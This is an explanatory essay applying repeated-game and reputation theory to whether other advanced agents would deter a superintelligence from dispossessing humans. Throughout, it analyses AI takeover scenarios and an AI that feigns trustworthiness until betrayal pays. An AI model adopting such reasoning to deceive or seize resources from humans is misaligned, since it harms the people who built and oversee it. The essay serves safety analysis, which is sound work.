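# Reputation among superintelligences: would other advanced agents punish a single betrayal?

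## The claim and the conditions it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introductory text, people mostly use the word for hypothetical future AIs. Writers on AI safety worry that a superintelligence with its own aims could take whatever humans own, and that humans could neither stop nor punish it.

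Some people think a superintelligent AI might not rob or kill humans even if it were strong enough to, because it may also have to deal with other advanced agents, such as rival AIs or alien civilisations. If those agents learned that it had robbed or killed people who cooperated with it, they would take the betrayal as a sign of how it would treat them, and would stop trusting it. Even an AI that cared nothing for humans would therefore spare them if it wanted to trade with the other agents, or just wanted to be left in peace.

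Defection, or betrayal, is taking a gain at the expense of a party that cooperated or was promised cooperation. This includes breaking an explicit deal, but also seizing the property of people who built the AI and kept it running without any such deal. An observer is an agent that was not the victim of a betrayal but may learn of it and deal with the betrayer later. Reputation is what observers believe about an agent's future conduct because of its past conduct. Third-party punishment is any loss that an observer imposes on the betrayer, whether by going to war or just by refusing to deal.

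Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* defends the claim for a world of many AIs, in which each AI would fear becoming the next target once others had dispossessed humans. The economist Robin Hanson gave an earlier version in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He expected robots to respect human property if they used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

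In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the claim. They argue that other AIs would not see an AI that robs humans as a thief, just as people don't see a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn as a thief. They add that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, and so may not have to guess at each other's honesty.

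### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study betrayal through the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and that Albert Tucker later dressed up as a story about two prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* has another story for it, which is closer to trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap than none. Each must either give the other a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). With a common choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

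| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | Bill 3, Rose 3 | Bill 0, Rose 5 |
| **Bill defects** | Bill 5, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by giving and 5 by keeping his cap. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Bill does better by defecting whatever Rose does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Rose, and the two end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Bill can work out his choice from his own four payoffs, without knowing anything about Rose's character or intelligence, and any other numbers in the same order would lead him to the same choice.

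Repetition can change the result, because a player who expects to meet the same partner again may lose later what it gains now. But humans may not be able to offer a superintelligence another round. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a large share of the universe's resources. The humans have to cooperate first. The AI later chooses between 3 for keeping the deal and 5 for breaking it, and for the humans this is the last round, because they can no longer retaliate.

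Humans could in principle protect themselves earlier by making the deal only with an AI that will keep it. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* that humans can't tell such an AI from one that is lying. They would treat both alike, so the AI gains nothing by being honest.

That leaves enforcement to the observers. On the reputation argument, the last round with humans is not the last round with everybody.

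The mildest response an observer can make to a betrayal is to avoid the betrayer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which either player may decline to play and both then get a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, declining gives 2, and cooperating with a defector gives 0. An observer that would cooperate, and thinks the other player will do so with probability *p*, expects 3*p* from playing, so it plays only if *p* is above two thirds. A betrayal that lowers *p* from 90% to 70% therefore leaves the betrayer no worse off, but if *p* falls to 60%, the observer declines and the betrayer loses the deal.

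The betrayal brings in 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Each deal the betrayer is then refused leaves it with 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, two refusals cancel the gain and a third makes the betrayal a net loss. If later payoffs count for less, it takes more refusals.

### Five conditions

For the prospect of a bad reputation to restrain an AI, five things have to hold:

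1. Other agents that matter to the AI exist, or will exist.
2. They learn of the betrayal.
3. They take it as evidence about how the AI will treat them.
4. They act on that evidence, even at a cost to themselves.
5. What the AI loses through their action exceeds what it gained by the betrayal.

The AI's restraint depends on whether it believes other advanced agents are watching, even if that belief is wrong.

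An agent matters only if it has something the AI wants or can harm the AI. Katja Grace's early post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives the limiting case, in which an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined need not worry about the law because it already has a majority on its own. Counting agents is also harder than it looks. A thousand copies of one AI may all work toward the same end, and Yudkowsky and Soares would call them a single AI because they don't seriously compete with each other. Such copies are poor candidates for observers. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs that start out separate might build one successor to represent their combined goals, or find a way to fuse.

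Whether observers learn of a betrayal depends on who can see it. Game theorists call monitoring public when everyone sees each action, and private when only the parties involved do. Private monitoring is a serious problem for the claim, because the victims of a thorough betrayal do not survive to report it. Even an observer who knows that the humans are gone must work out who killed them and that they had been cooperating at the time, since the death of a species in a war it started would not be evidence of betrayal.

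Observers who know all this must still decide what the betrayal implies for their own dealings with the betrayer. Betraying one party lowers trust in every kind of dealing if reputation is general, but only in similar dealings if it is partial. An AI that plunders humans may break agreements whenever it benefits from doing so, or only when the other party is too weak to object, and the plunder is consistent with both. In the second case, a strong observer has little to fear unless it expects to be weak itself one day.

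Grace describes a further inference, about the onlookers more than the betrayer's character. Once a coalition has successfully pillaged one minority, everyone has more reason to expect others to join in the next time, and so more reason to join in themselves. This fear of precedent can affect behavior even if nobody learns anything new about any AI's honesty, and Assadi relies on it at least as much as on reputation in the strict sense.

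The observers must then act, and they could refuse to deal with the betrayer for two reasons. An observer that now distrusts the betrayer makes no sacrifice by staying away, because with *p* below two thirds in the optional game, it does better by refusing than by cooperating. Refusing is a sacrifice when the betrayer is still a profitable partner. At a *p* of 90%, an observer that stays away gives up an expected 2.7 and takes 2, purely to punish a wrong done to someone else. It would prefer that other observers did the punishing. Human law, in Grace's account, partly solves this problem by extending the pressure to bystanders, since people whom a conspirator approaches risk punishment if they fail to report him. Superintelligences might not have any such arrangement, and if they did, it might not cover crimes against humans.

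The comparison of loss and gain brings the other conditions together. Let *G* be the gain from the betrayal, *L* the loss if observers do act, and *q* the probability, in the AI's estimate, that they exist, learn, draw the relevant conclusion and act. An AI that weighs outcomes by their probability holds back if

*qL* > *G*.

The probability *q* is the product of four probabilities: that observers exist, that they learn of the betrayal if they exist, that they take it as a bad sign if they learn of it, and that they act if they see it that way. If each were one half, *q* would be one sixteenth, and *L* would have to be more than sixteen times *G*.

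A small *q* doesn't defeat the claim by itself, because a long future of trade with peers might be worth far more than sixteen times the Earth, but a low enough *q* would cancel out even that. Much also depends on *G*, the difference between what the AI gets by betrayal and what it would have had anyway. If sparing humans means leaving them most of the Earth, *G* is large. If it means leaving them a small corner of what the AI can reach, *G* may be tiny by the AI's standards, though the AI would still need some reason to give it up.

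### Two settings

There are two quite different situations in which an AI might worry about its reputation.

In one scenario, several AIs of comparable power share the Earth. It would be hard for one of them to dispossess humanity without the others noticing. It is less certain what the others would infer, whether they would act, and whether the betrayer would lose enough to be deterred. The observers may also be accomplices. Several AIs could rob humans together and divide the proceeds, in which case none of them is a bystander, and each already knows that its partners are willing to betray others.

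In the other scenario, one AI has outgrown every rival on Earth and does not know whether it will later meet an equal. That equal could be an alien civilisation, an AI built by aliens, or whoever might be running a simulation that the AI lives in. The AI cannot be sure that any such observers exist or that they could find out what happened on Earth. Betrayal would benefit it immediately, while any loss might come much later or never.

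People disagree about which of the two is more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a single AI will use a first-mover advantage to dominate the rest, but call the question hard. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself on a fixed supply of chips, at only 5–10%. He concedes that if one AI did surpass all of civilisation in this way, nobody would be left to draw a lesson from what it did to humans. His defence therefore applies only if power on Earth is shared.

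Evidence about AIs on the same planet does not apply to aliens without extra assumptions, or the reverse. If traders in the same port shun a known cheat, that is some reason to think that AIs on the same planet might do the same, but it has no bearing on whether aliens exist.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can observe a superintelligence deciding whether to betray someone, so evidence about the claim has to come from elsewhere. Humans are the obvious substitute, but Grace points out that most people don't want to rob the elderly or the left-handed, and would leave them alone even if they could rob them safely. The safety of these groups is therefore poor evidence that fear of consequences protects the weak. Studying sociopaths doesn't resolve this problem, since they live among people who have empathy and presumably adjust their behavior to that. Grace suggests looking at those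 whom most people wouldn't mind stealing from, such as criminals, hated minorities, certain foreigners and the dead. Her impression is that they usually fare much better than they would without law, but she says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related difficulty about promises. Humans sometimes keep their word when it no longer benefits them, and the standard explanation is that a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when reputation is at stake. An AI need not share that distaste. A merchant who honours a contract may therefore be acting partly on an instinct that a superintelligence would lack.

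The remaining evidence is indirect. Formal models show exactly when the loss of trade deters betrayal, what an observer should infer from a betrayal, and what changes if agents can inspect each other, but the results apply only to the agents the modeller defined. The record of merchants, lenders and online sellers shows what cheats have actually lost, mostly among parties of roughly similar strength. States have betrayed allies and have also broken treaties with much weaker peoples, which is closer to the imbalance between a superintelligence and humanity. In experiments with people and with language models, researchers can control what observers know and what they give up to punish a betrayal, but the stakes are small and the language models learned from human writing. Arguments about AIs and alien civilisations concern superintelligences directly, but are not based on observations of them.

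## Formal models of repeated dealing: when lost future trade outweighs the gain

In a repeated game, players play the same game round after round and can base each move on earlier rounds. The outcome depends heavily on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. At a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next round and 0.81 if it comes the round after. A player may discount later payoffs because it is impatient or because the game may end first. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, even a perfectly patient player has a δ of 0.9.

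### Two players who keep meeting

Suppose Bill and Rose play the cap game every round, with no fixed end. The payoff to each player is *T* = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation and *P* = 1 for mutual defection. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until either player has defected and always defecting from then on.

If Bill keeps cooperating, he gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. If he defects now, he gets *T* once and *P* in every later round. He does at least as well by cooperating if

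*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the cap payoffs, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The economist Alexander Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the condition in a form that is easier to extend. The one-off gain cannot exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the defector's loss in each later round. Bill gains 2 once and then loses 2 per round, so δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 1, which again means δ must be at least 0.5.

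At such a δ the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect because this holds after every possible history, which makes the threat credible. Once Bill has defected, Rose expects him to keep defecting, so her best reply is to defect as well.

If Rose can only refuse to play, the threat is weaker. In the optional version of the game, refusal leaves Bill with 2 per round instead of 1, so the required δ rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds.

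δ also depends on the time between rounds. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year has a δ of 0.99 if it deals with its partner once a year. If it deals once a century, its δ is 0.99 to the hundredth power, about 0.37, and grim trigger no longer deters it. AIs on the same planet could presumably deal with each other very often, but partners in different star systems would have to wait years for a reply.

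### Punishment by third parties

Grim trigger works only if the victim survives to use it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which also reports such games played by language models, analyses a case in which only third parties can punish. In its donation game, a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Players alternate between the two roles each round, and no two players ever meet twice, so a recipient can never help its donor in return. Players can only practise indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others.

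Suppose monitoring is public and all players give as long as nobody has ever refused. A donor that gives pays *c* now, receives *b* next round, pays *c* again in the round after, and so on. Its total is

−*c* + δ*b* − δ²*c* + δ³*b* − … = (δ*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round, because all giving stops. Giving is at least as good if

δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the giver of a gift loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, a δ of one third is enough to sustain cooperation. This condition doesn't depend on the number of players. As Wolitzky points out, there is no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in a larger group if everyone sees everything.

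Third parties can also protect a partner that is too weak to protect itself. Wolitzky describes two prisoner's dilemmas with different temptations, where cooperation in one survives only because a defection there ends cooperation in both. Suppose an AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 1 per round from trade with humans and 1 per round from trade with another AI. Each trade is worth 9 in future rounds. The AI could gain 12 by robbing the humans, or 2 by robbing the other AI. The humans can't deter it on their own, because 12 is more than 9. But if robbing either party ends both trades, the AI loses 18, which is more than the 14 it could gain by robbing both at once.

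This is the simplest form of the reputation argument, and it works if the other AI sees the robbery and responds by ending its own trade with the robber.

### Strangers and contagion

In many groups, no member sees every interaction. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. In the model, as described in Pei (2023), *Lecture 16*, an even number of players pair off at random in each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. They see what their partner does but not who the partner is, and learn nothing about other pairs. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defection then defects against everybody.

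A defection therefore spreads. The victim cheats its next partner, who cheats the one after, until the original defector repeatedly meets players who defect. At first the number of defecting players roughly doubles each round, so going from a thousand players to a million delays the punishment by only about ten rounds. Wolitzky's condition for *N* players is that (1 − δ) log *N* be small, which is quite permissive.

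Kandori's threat depends on the victim retaliating, which the victim may not want to do. A player cheated in the first round knows that hardly anyone else is defecting yet. If it defects in turn, defection will spread and eventually hurt it too, so a patient victim may prefer to absorb the loss and go on cooperating. The threat is fully credible only if a player loses a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and Pei notes that the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

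Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. In his version, as Pei explains it, all players see a random number after each round, and with some probability it triggers an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Ellison chose the probability so that a player is indifferent between cooperating and starting an infection. Once an infection has started, one more infected player makes less difference, so a victim prefers to defect. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Ellison also showed that they can do without the random number if they split the rounds into, say, ten interleaved games, so that a defection affects only one round in ten.

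In both models, punishment starts with the victim, who has to survive and keep dealing with others. Punishment would therefore not spread to the other AIs if an AI killed everyone it betrayed, or if its victims had never traded with those other AIs.

Contagion is also fragile. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, quote Kandori's complaint that it punishes innocent players and breaks down with a little noise. Ellison's version can withstand small random errors, but he conceded that one "crazy" player who always defects would ruin it. Sugaya and Wolitzky go further and prove that if each player has some fixed chance of always defecting, cooperation nearly disappears in a large enough anonymous group, however patient the other players are and whatever strategies they use. A normal player who imitates these defectors raises their number by one. Nobody can predict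 that number in a large group, so the others react very little and the imitator goes largely unpunished.

Recognising one's partners is not enough to sustain cooperation in a large group whose members rarely meet the same partner twice, because each player learns about only one other player per round. If partners exchange blacklists of known defectors before they play, cooperation again requires only that (1 − δ) log *N* be small, where δ is the discount factor and *N* is the number of players. A newer paper by the same economists, *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), gives a more general result that cooperation is impossible if the information that monitoring provides per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future.

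A few superintelligences on one planet would probably know each other and could exchange information easily, so the problems of large anonymous groups may not affect them much. That doesn't mean they would learn of the betrayal.

### Does private monitoring rule out cooperation?

Zhu and colleagues prove four propositions about the donation game:

- If the number of rounds is finite and known, universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.
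- If the game never ends but monitoring is private, universal defection is again the only one.
- If the game never ends and monitoring is public, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ ≥ *c*/*b*.
- If the recipient is the only witness but sends a public message about what the donor did, the same condition is enough.

The result on private monitoring differs from Kandori's, even though players in both models see only their own dealings, because its proof relies on two assumptions. Zhu and colleagues assume that the other players' strategies depend only on public information. This rules out contagion, because a victim cannot start defecting in response to what happened to it. They also assume that no pair meets twice, which in an endless game requires an unlimited supply of partners. Kandori's population is finite, so a chain of defections eventually leads back to the original defector. Wolitzky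 notes that contagion does fail in an infinite population with random pairing, because a defector is very unlikely to meet anyone connected to its victim soon enough for it to matter.

Private monitoring therefore makes third-party punishment impossible when news of a betrayal cannot spread through either messages or the behaviour of survivors, but not in general.

### One large prize

In most of these models the temptation is the same in every round. An AI that could seize everything humans own faces one unusually large temptation and then a long series of ordinary deals. As before, *G* is its one-off gain and *q* the chance that other agents punish it. Let *v* be the value of the trade it would then lose in each later round. If punishment starts in the next round and never ends, the total loss *L* is δ*v* + δ²*v* + …, or δ*v*/(1 − δ). The threat deters the AI only if

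*G* ≤ *q*δ*v*/(1 − δ).

With *v* = 1, the largest prize that the AI would give up is:

| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***q* = 1** | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| ***q* = 0.5** | 4.5 | 49.5 | 499.5 |
| ***q* = 0.1** | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 |

At a δ of 0.99, an AI that is certain of punishment would forgo a prize of 50, since that is below the limit of 99. If it puts the chance of punishment at 10%, the limit falls to 9.9 and it takes the prize. If punishment is certain (*q* = 1) but the others take an extra hundred rounds to find out about the betrayal, the limit drops from 99 to about 36, so the AI again takes the prize. The value of *v* is also smaller than it looks if a betrayer can come back under a new name, because, as Wolitzky notes, the betrayer then never does worse than a newcomer.

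Economists do not expect community enforcement to work best when stakes are high. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* presents a model that links the benefits of such enforcement to low-stakes relationships, such as networks for advice or job recommendations.

For any fixed prize, a high enough δ makes the threat sufficient, and one might expect a superintelligence with a very long future to be extremely patient. But this works only if the prize is something the AI enjoys once. Land, energy and factories go on producing. Suppose that what the AI takes yields *w* in every round, starting now. The gain is then *w*/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

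*w* ≤ *q*δ*v*.

The factor 1/(1 − δ) has dropped out. As δ approaches 1, the condition approaches *w* ≤ *qv*, and more patience doesn't help beyond that. With *v* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, an AI takes anything that yields more per round than a tenth of what it earns from trade. This version seems more realistic to me, since most of what humans could lose to an AI is productive.

### A betrayal that makes the betrayer stronger

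Taking over human resources is likely to lower both *q* and *v*, and the AI's decision depends on their values after the betrayal. Other agents may not dare to punish an AI that has just doubled its strength, which lowers *q*. The AI can also now make some of what it used to buy, which lowers *v*. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff made a similar point about states that default on their debts but can still save abroad.

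Suppose *q* was 0.8 and *v* was 1 before the betrayal. At a δ of 0.99, the AI seems to risk an expected loss of 79.2, more than enough to deter it from taking a prize of 50. If its new strength halves both *q* and *v*, the expected loss is only 0.4 × 0.5 × 99 = 19.8, so it takes the prize. An AI that can foresee this will use the lower figure. *q* could instead rise if the takeover frightens the other agents into an alliance, but they would then be reacting to the AI's strength as much as to its dishonesty.

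Valuing the future can even make conflict worse. In the model in Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, the more agents value the future, the more wasteful their conflict becomes. Faster potential growth in resources and more effective means of conflict have the same effect in the model. People fear roughly this situation with a superintelligence, which would have a long future and could quickly put captured resources to use.

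### The last round

All these threats depend on there being future rounds. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing they do in it can affect later payoffs, so both defect. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) states the standard result that with any finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. The paper looks for a way to get cooperation by supposing that players who cooperate come to find defection less attractive. This may well be true of people, but there is no particular reason to expect it of a superintelligence.

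Third parties don't remove the problem of a predictable last round, as Zhu and colleagues show in their first proposition for the donation game with public monitoring. For an AI, the last round would come when it no longer needs anything from anyone and no longer fears them. If the other agents can predict that moment, they expect it to betray them then, however well it has treated humans. They therefore have no reason to reward it for a good record in the round before, so it has no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

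Cooperation need not unravel when the end is uncertain, provided that the chance of another round stays high. In the cap game, grim trigger works only if that chance is at least 50% each round. Deterring betrayal for a prize of 50, with *v* = 1 and certain punishment, requires a chance of at least 50/51, or about 98%. An AI that is pulling ahead of its rivals might think another round is less likely than that.

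### Why an observer might not punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing is easy once everyone expects defection, because defecting is then also the best move in the current round. Punishing is often harder in trade. Pei describes a game in which sellers choose the quality of their goods and buyers decide whether to trust them. A buyer cheated by one seller still expects the next to be honest, so it gains nothing by refusing to buy, and simple contagion fails. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz found an intricate equilibrium that works in large groups. Buyers delay punishment through a long opening phase, until they believe so many others have also seen cheating that their own choice makes little difference.

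An observer may also damage its own reputation by punishing. In the gossip equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues construct, donors refuse to give to anyone labelled a defector in a public message, and recipients report truthfully what donors did. But a truthful report of a justified refusal is also "defect". The punisher would then be labelled a defector too and lose later gifts, so it would do better to give to the known defector. Their proof does not cover this case.

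Wolitzky discusses the same difficulty for records that list only an agent's own past moves. If the cap payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 0.5 by cooperating with a defector. A player will cooperate with cooperators only if a good record is worth at least 1 more than a bad one. It will punish defectors only if a good record is worth at most 0.5 more, because otherwise it would cooperate with them to protect its record. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so with these payoffs cooperation cannot survive in any equilibrium where each player strictly prefers its own strategy.

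Two changes to the model make cooperation easier to sustain. The first is to make an agent's record depend on both players' moves, so that observers can tell a justified refusal from a betrayal. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that this makes much more cooperation possible. The second change is to let players punish by refusing to trade. A player that expects its partner to cooperate doesn't want to refuse, so a refusal is unlikely to be a disguised betrayal. This favours the reputation argument, which relies mostly on agents refusing to trade with a betrayer.

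But the betrayer may be able to keep observers trading with it by making up their losses. Wolitzky describes a model of informal lending by Dean Karlan and colleagues in which a borrower who defaults can compensate third parties. Suppose an AI can gain 10 by betraying humans. Its relationship with the humans is worth 1 to it, its relationship with an observer is worth 12, and the observer's relationship with the humans is worth 2 to the observer. If betrayal would end both of the AI's relationships, it would lose 13, so it would hold back. But if it gives the observer 2 to make up for losing the humans, it loses only 3 in total and comes out 7 ahead. In this model, observers who gain little from humans don't protect them much.

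### Universal defection is also an equilibrium

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, it is never the only one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their game with gossip still has an equilibrium in which every donor refuses regardless of the messages, because no single donor can gain by giving. Likewise, if Bill and Rose each expect the other to defect in every round, each does best by defecting, even at a δ of 0.99.

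According to the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient players who see all of each other's actions can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. This guarantees little to a powerless party, because the others can force it down to almost nothing. In one equilibrium, AIs refuse to deal with any AI that robs humans. In another, they keep their promises to each other, punish any AI that breaks one, and ignore what happens to humans. No AI can gain in this second equilibrium by being the only one to treat humans better, because nobody rewards it.

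Both equilibria exist under the same conditions, so we can't tell which one the AIs would end up in just from knowing that they are patient and well informed. Wolitzky mentions that the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call this the "missing choreographer" problem, and in 2022 he knew of no work on whether it gets harder in larger groups when the game is repeated. The models therefore show that other agents could punish an AI for betraying humans, and that the threat of punishment could be enough to deter it. To predict that they would, we also need to know what they expect of each other and whether they think a betrayal of humans has anything to do with them.

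## Formal models of inference: what a betrayal tells an observer with different values

An observer that doesn't care about humans has little reason to punish an agent for betraying them unless the betrayal changes what the observer expects to happen to itself. The standard way to work out that change is to use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis when new evidence arrives. The observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

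### Three hypotheses about one agent

Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses about an AI:

- The AI is an opportunist, which betrays anyone whenever that pays (prior 0.2).
- The AI is selective, and keeps faith only with parties that can check on it or retaliate (0.5).
- The AI is faithful, and keeps faith with everyone (0.3).

The AI then gets a profitable chance to betray a weak party and takes it. An opportunist or a selective AI would certainly do this, while a faithful AI would do it with probability 0.05, perhaps by mistake. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 for the opportunist, 0.5 for the selective AI and 0.015 for the faithful AI. These add up to 0.715, so the probability that the AI is an opportunist is now 0.2/0.715, or about 0.28.

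If the AI betrays an equal instead, the likelihoods are 1, 0.05 and 0.05, because a selective AI would rarely do that. The products are 0.2, 0.025 and 0.015, and the probability of an opportunist rises to 0.83.

| | Before | After betrayal of a weak party | After betrayal of an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opportunist** | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| **Selective** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Faithful** | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

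Both a selective and a faithful AI would treat a strong observer, one they count as able to retaliate, fairly 95% of the time. The observer therefore puts the chance of fair treatment at 76% before any betrayal, 68% after the betrayal of a weak party and 16% after the betrayal of an equal. In the optional cap game, an observer plays if that chance is above two thirds. A strong observer would therefore keep dealing with an AI that had betrayed a weak party, since 68% is just above the threshold, but would refuse one that had betrayed an equal.

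The same robbery of a weak party looks far worse to a weak observer. Only a faithful AI would treat a weak observer fairly, so the observer's estimate of the chance of fair treatment falls from 28.5% to 2%. But the AI may not lose much, because the weak observer would already have declined the cap game at 28.5%, and a weak party probably has less to offer.

Further robberies of the weak hardly change the strong observer's estimate. Opportunists and selective AIs both rob the weak whenever they profit by it, so another robbery doesn't help the observer tell them apart. The probability that the AI is an opportunist never exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, however many weak parties it betrays.

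### Reputation as belief about a hidden type

An AI that knows others are watching may behave well to mislead them. Economists study this with games in which a player has a hidden type, and its reputation is the probability others assign to each type. The other players know it may be pretending and allow for this when they update those probabilities.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a monopolist that faces a series of potential competitors, one at a time. If a competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets more than 1. If it enters and the monopolist gives way, the competitor gets *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, the competitor gets *b* − 1 and the monopolist gets −1. A monopolist with these payoffs has no reason to fight the last competitor, so by the same backward reasoning as in a prisoner's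 dilemma with a known last round, it never fights. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect a real monopolist to fight early competitors to deter later ones.

Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it actually prefers to fight. An ordinary monopolist then fights too, as long as many competitors remain, because if it gave way once, the others would know it was ordinary and would all enter. With *n* competitors left, the next one stays out if it thinks the probability of a strong monopolist is above *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep the next one out when ten or more remain, since one half to the tenth power is 1/1,024.

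The ordinary monopolist bluffs less often when few competitors remain. Suppose three are left and the monopolist has a 1/10 probability of being strong. The next competitor enters because 1/10 is below the threshold of 1/8, and an ordinary monopolist then fights only a third of the time. A strong one always fights, so a fight raises that probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 1/4.

The same idea can produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) describes a model by Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Wilson in which one player may be able to play only tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Such players are rare, but they matter because others imitate them. A good reputation can therefore still be valuable in the early rounds, even when the last round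 is predictable. An opportunistic AI might treat humans well for a long time to pass as a faithful one, then betray them when few valuable deals remained.

Good behaviour is then weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. In the example with three hypotheses, an AI that passes up a profitable chance to rob a weak party must be faithful, since an opportunist or a selective AI would have taken it. Suppose instead that those two types pass up the chance 60% of the time to protect their reputations. The probability that the AI is faithful then rises only from 0.30 to 0.40.

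Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that similar results hold even if every competitor knows that the monopolist is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. AIs that had privately worked out each other's motives might therefore still act to protect a reputation that none of them believed.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. One long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once but have seen all previous play. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always plays the strategy it would most like to commit to. As its discount factor approaches 1, its payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it would get from a binding commitment. Repeated games without this uncertainty usually have both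 good and bad equilibria for the long-lived player, and the uncertainty eliminates the bad ones if the player is patient enough.

This helps humans only if the AI's favourite commitment includes them. An AI that trades with strong observers wants their trust. If those observers don't mind what happens to the weak, the AI would prefer to be known as faithful only to the strong, since it could then rob humans and keep its other partners. The theorem gives such an AI no reason to build a reputation for being faithful to everyone.

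Fudenberg and Levine also have to weaken their result for games in which players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. For example, a buyer who never places an order never learns whether the seller would have delivered. Observers of a superintelligence have a similar problem, because a selective AI and a faithful one behave alike until they have somebody at their mercy. The AI's treatment of humans might be the only evidence other agents ever get of which kind it is. Their interest in that evidence depends on whether they might end up at its mercy themselves.

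### Does distrust spread to other dealings?

Bulow and Rogoff argued that a government won't repay just to protect its reputation as a borrower if it can still save abroad after a default. Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, used the distinction between partial and general reputation to answer this argument. They point out that a defaulting government may also lose the trust of people who never lent it anything.

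In the 1997 working paper, Cole and Kehoe model a government that borrows from bankers every other period and hires workers every period. It can cheat either group. A normal government cares only about its own consumption, while an honest one also suffers a large loss whenever it breaks any contract. Nobody can see which type it is. A government that cheats the bankers proves that it isn't honest. Since the game has a last period, nobody will lend to or work for a government they know isn't honest, so it loses its workers as well.

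The size of the penalty depends on what the other relationship is worth. If the government had borrowed from two groups of bankers instead, it would lose both by defaulting on either, but this wouldn't support any more debt because it would default on both at once, doubling both its gain and its loss. Workers make a difference because they bring in a steady benefit.

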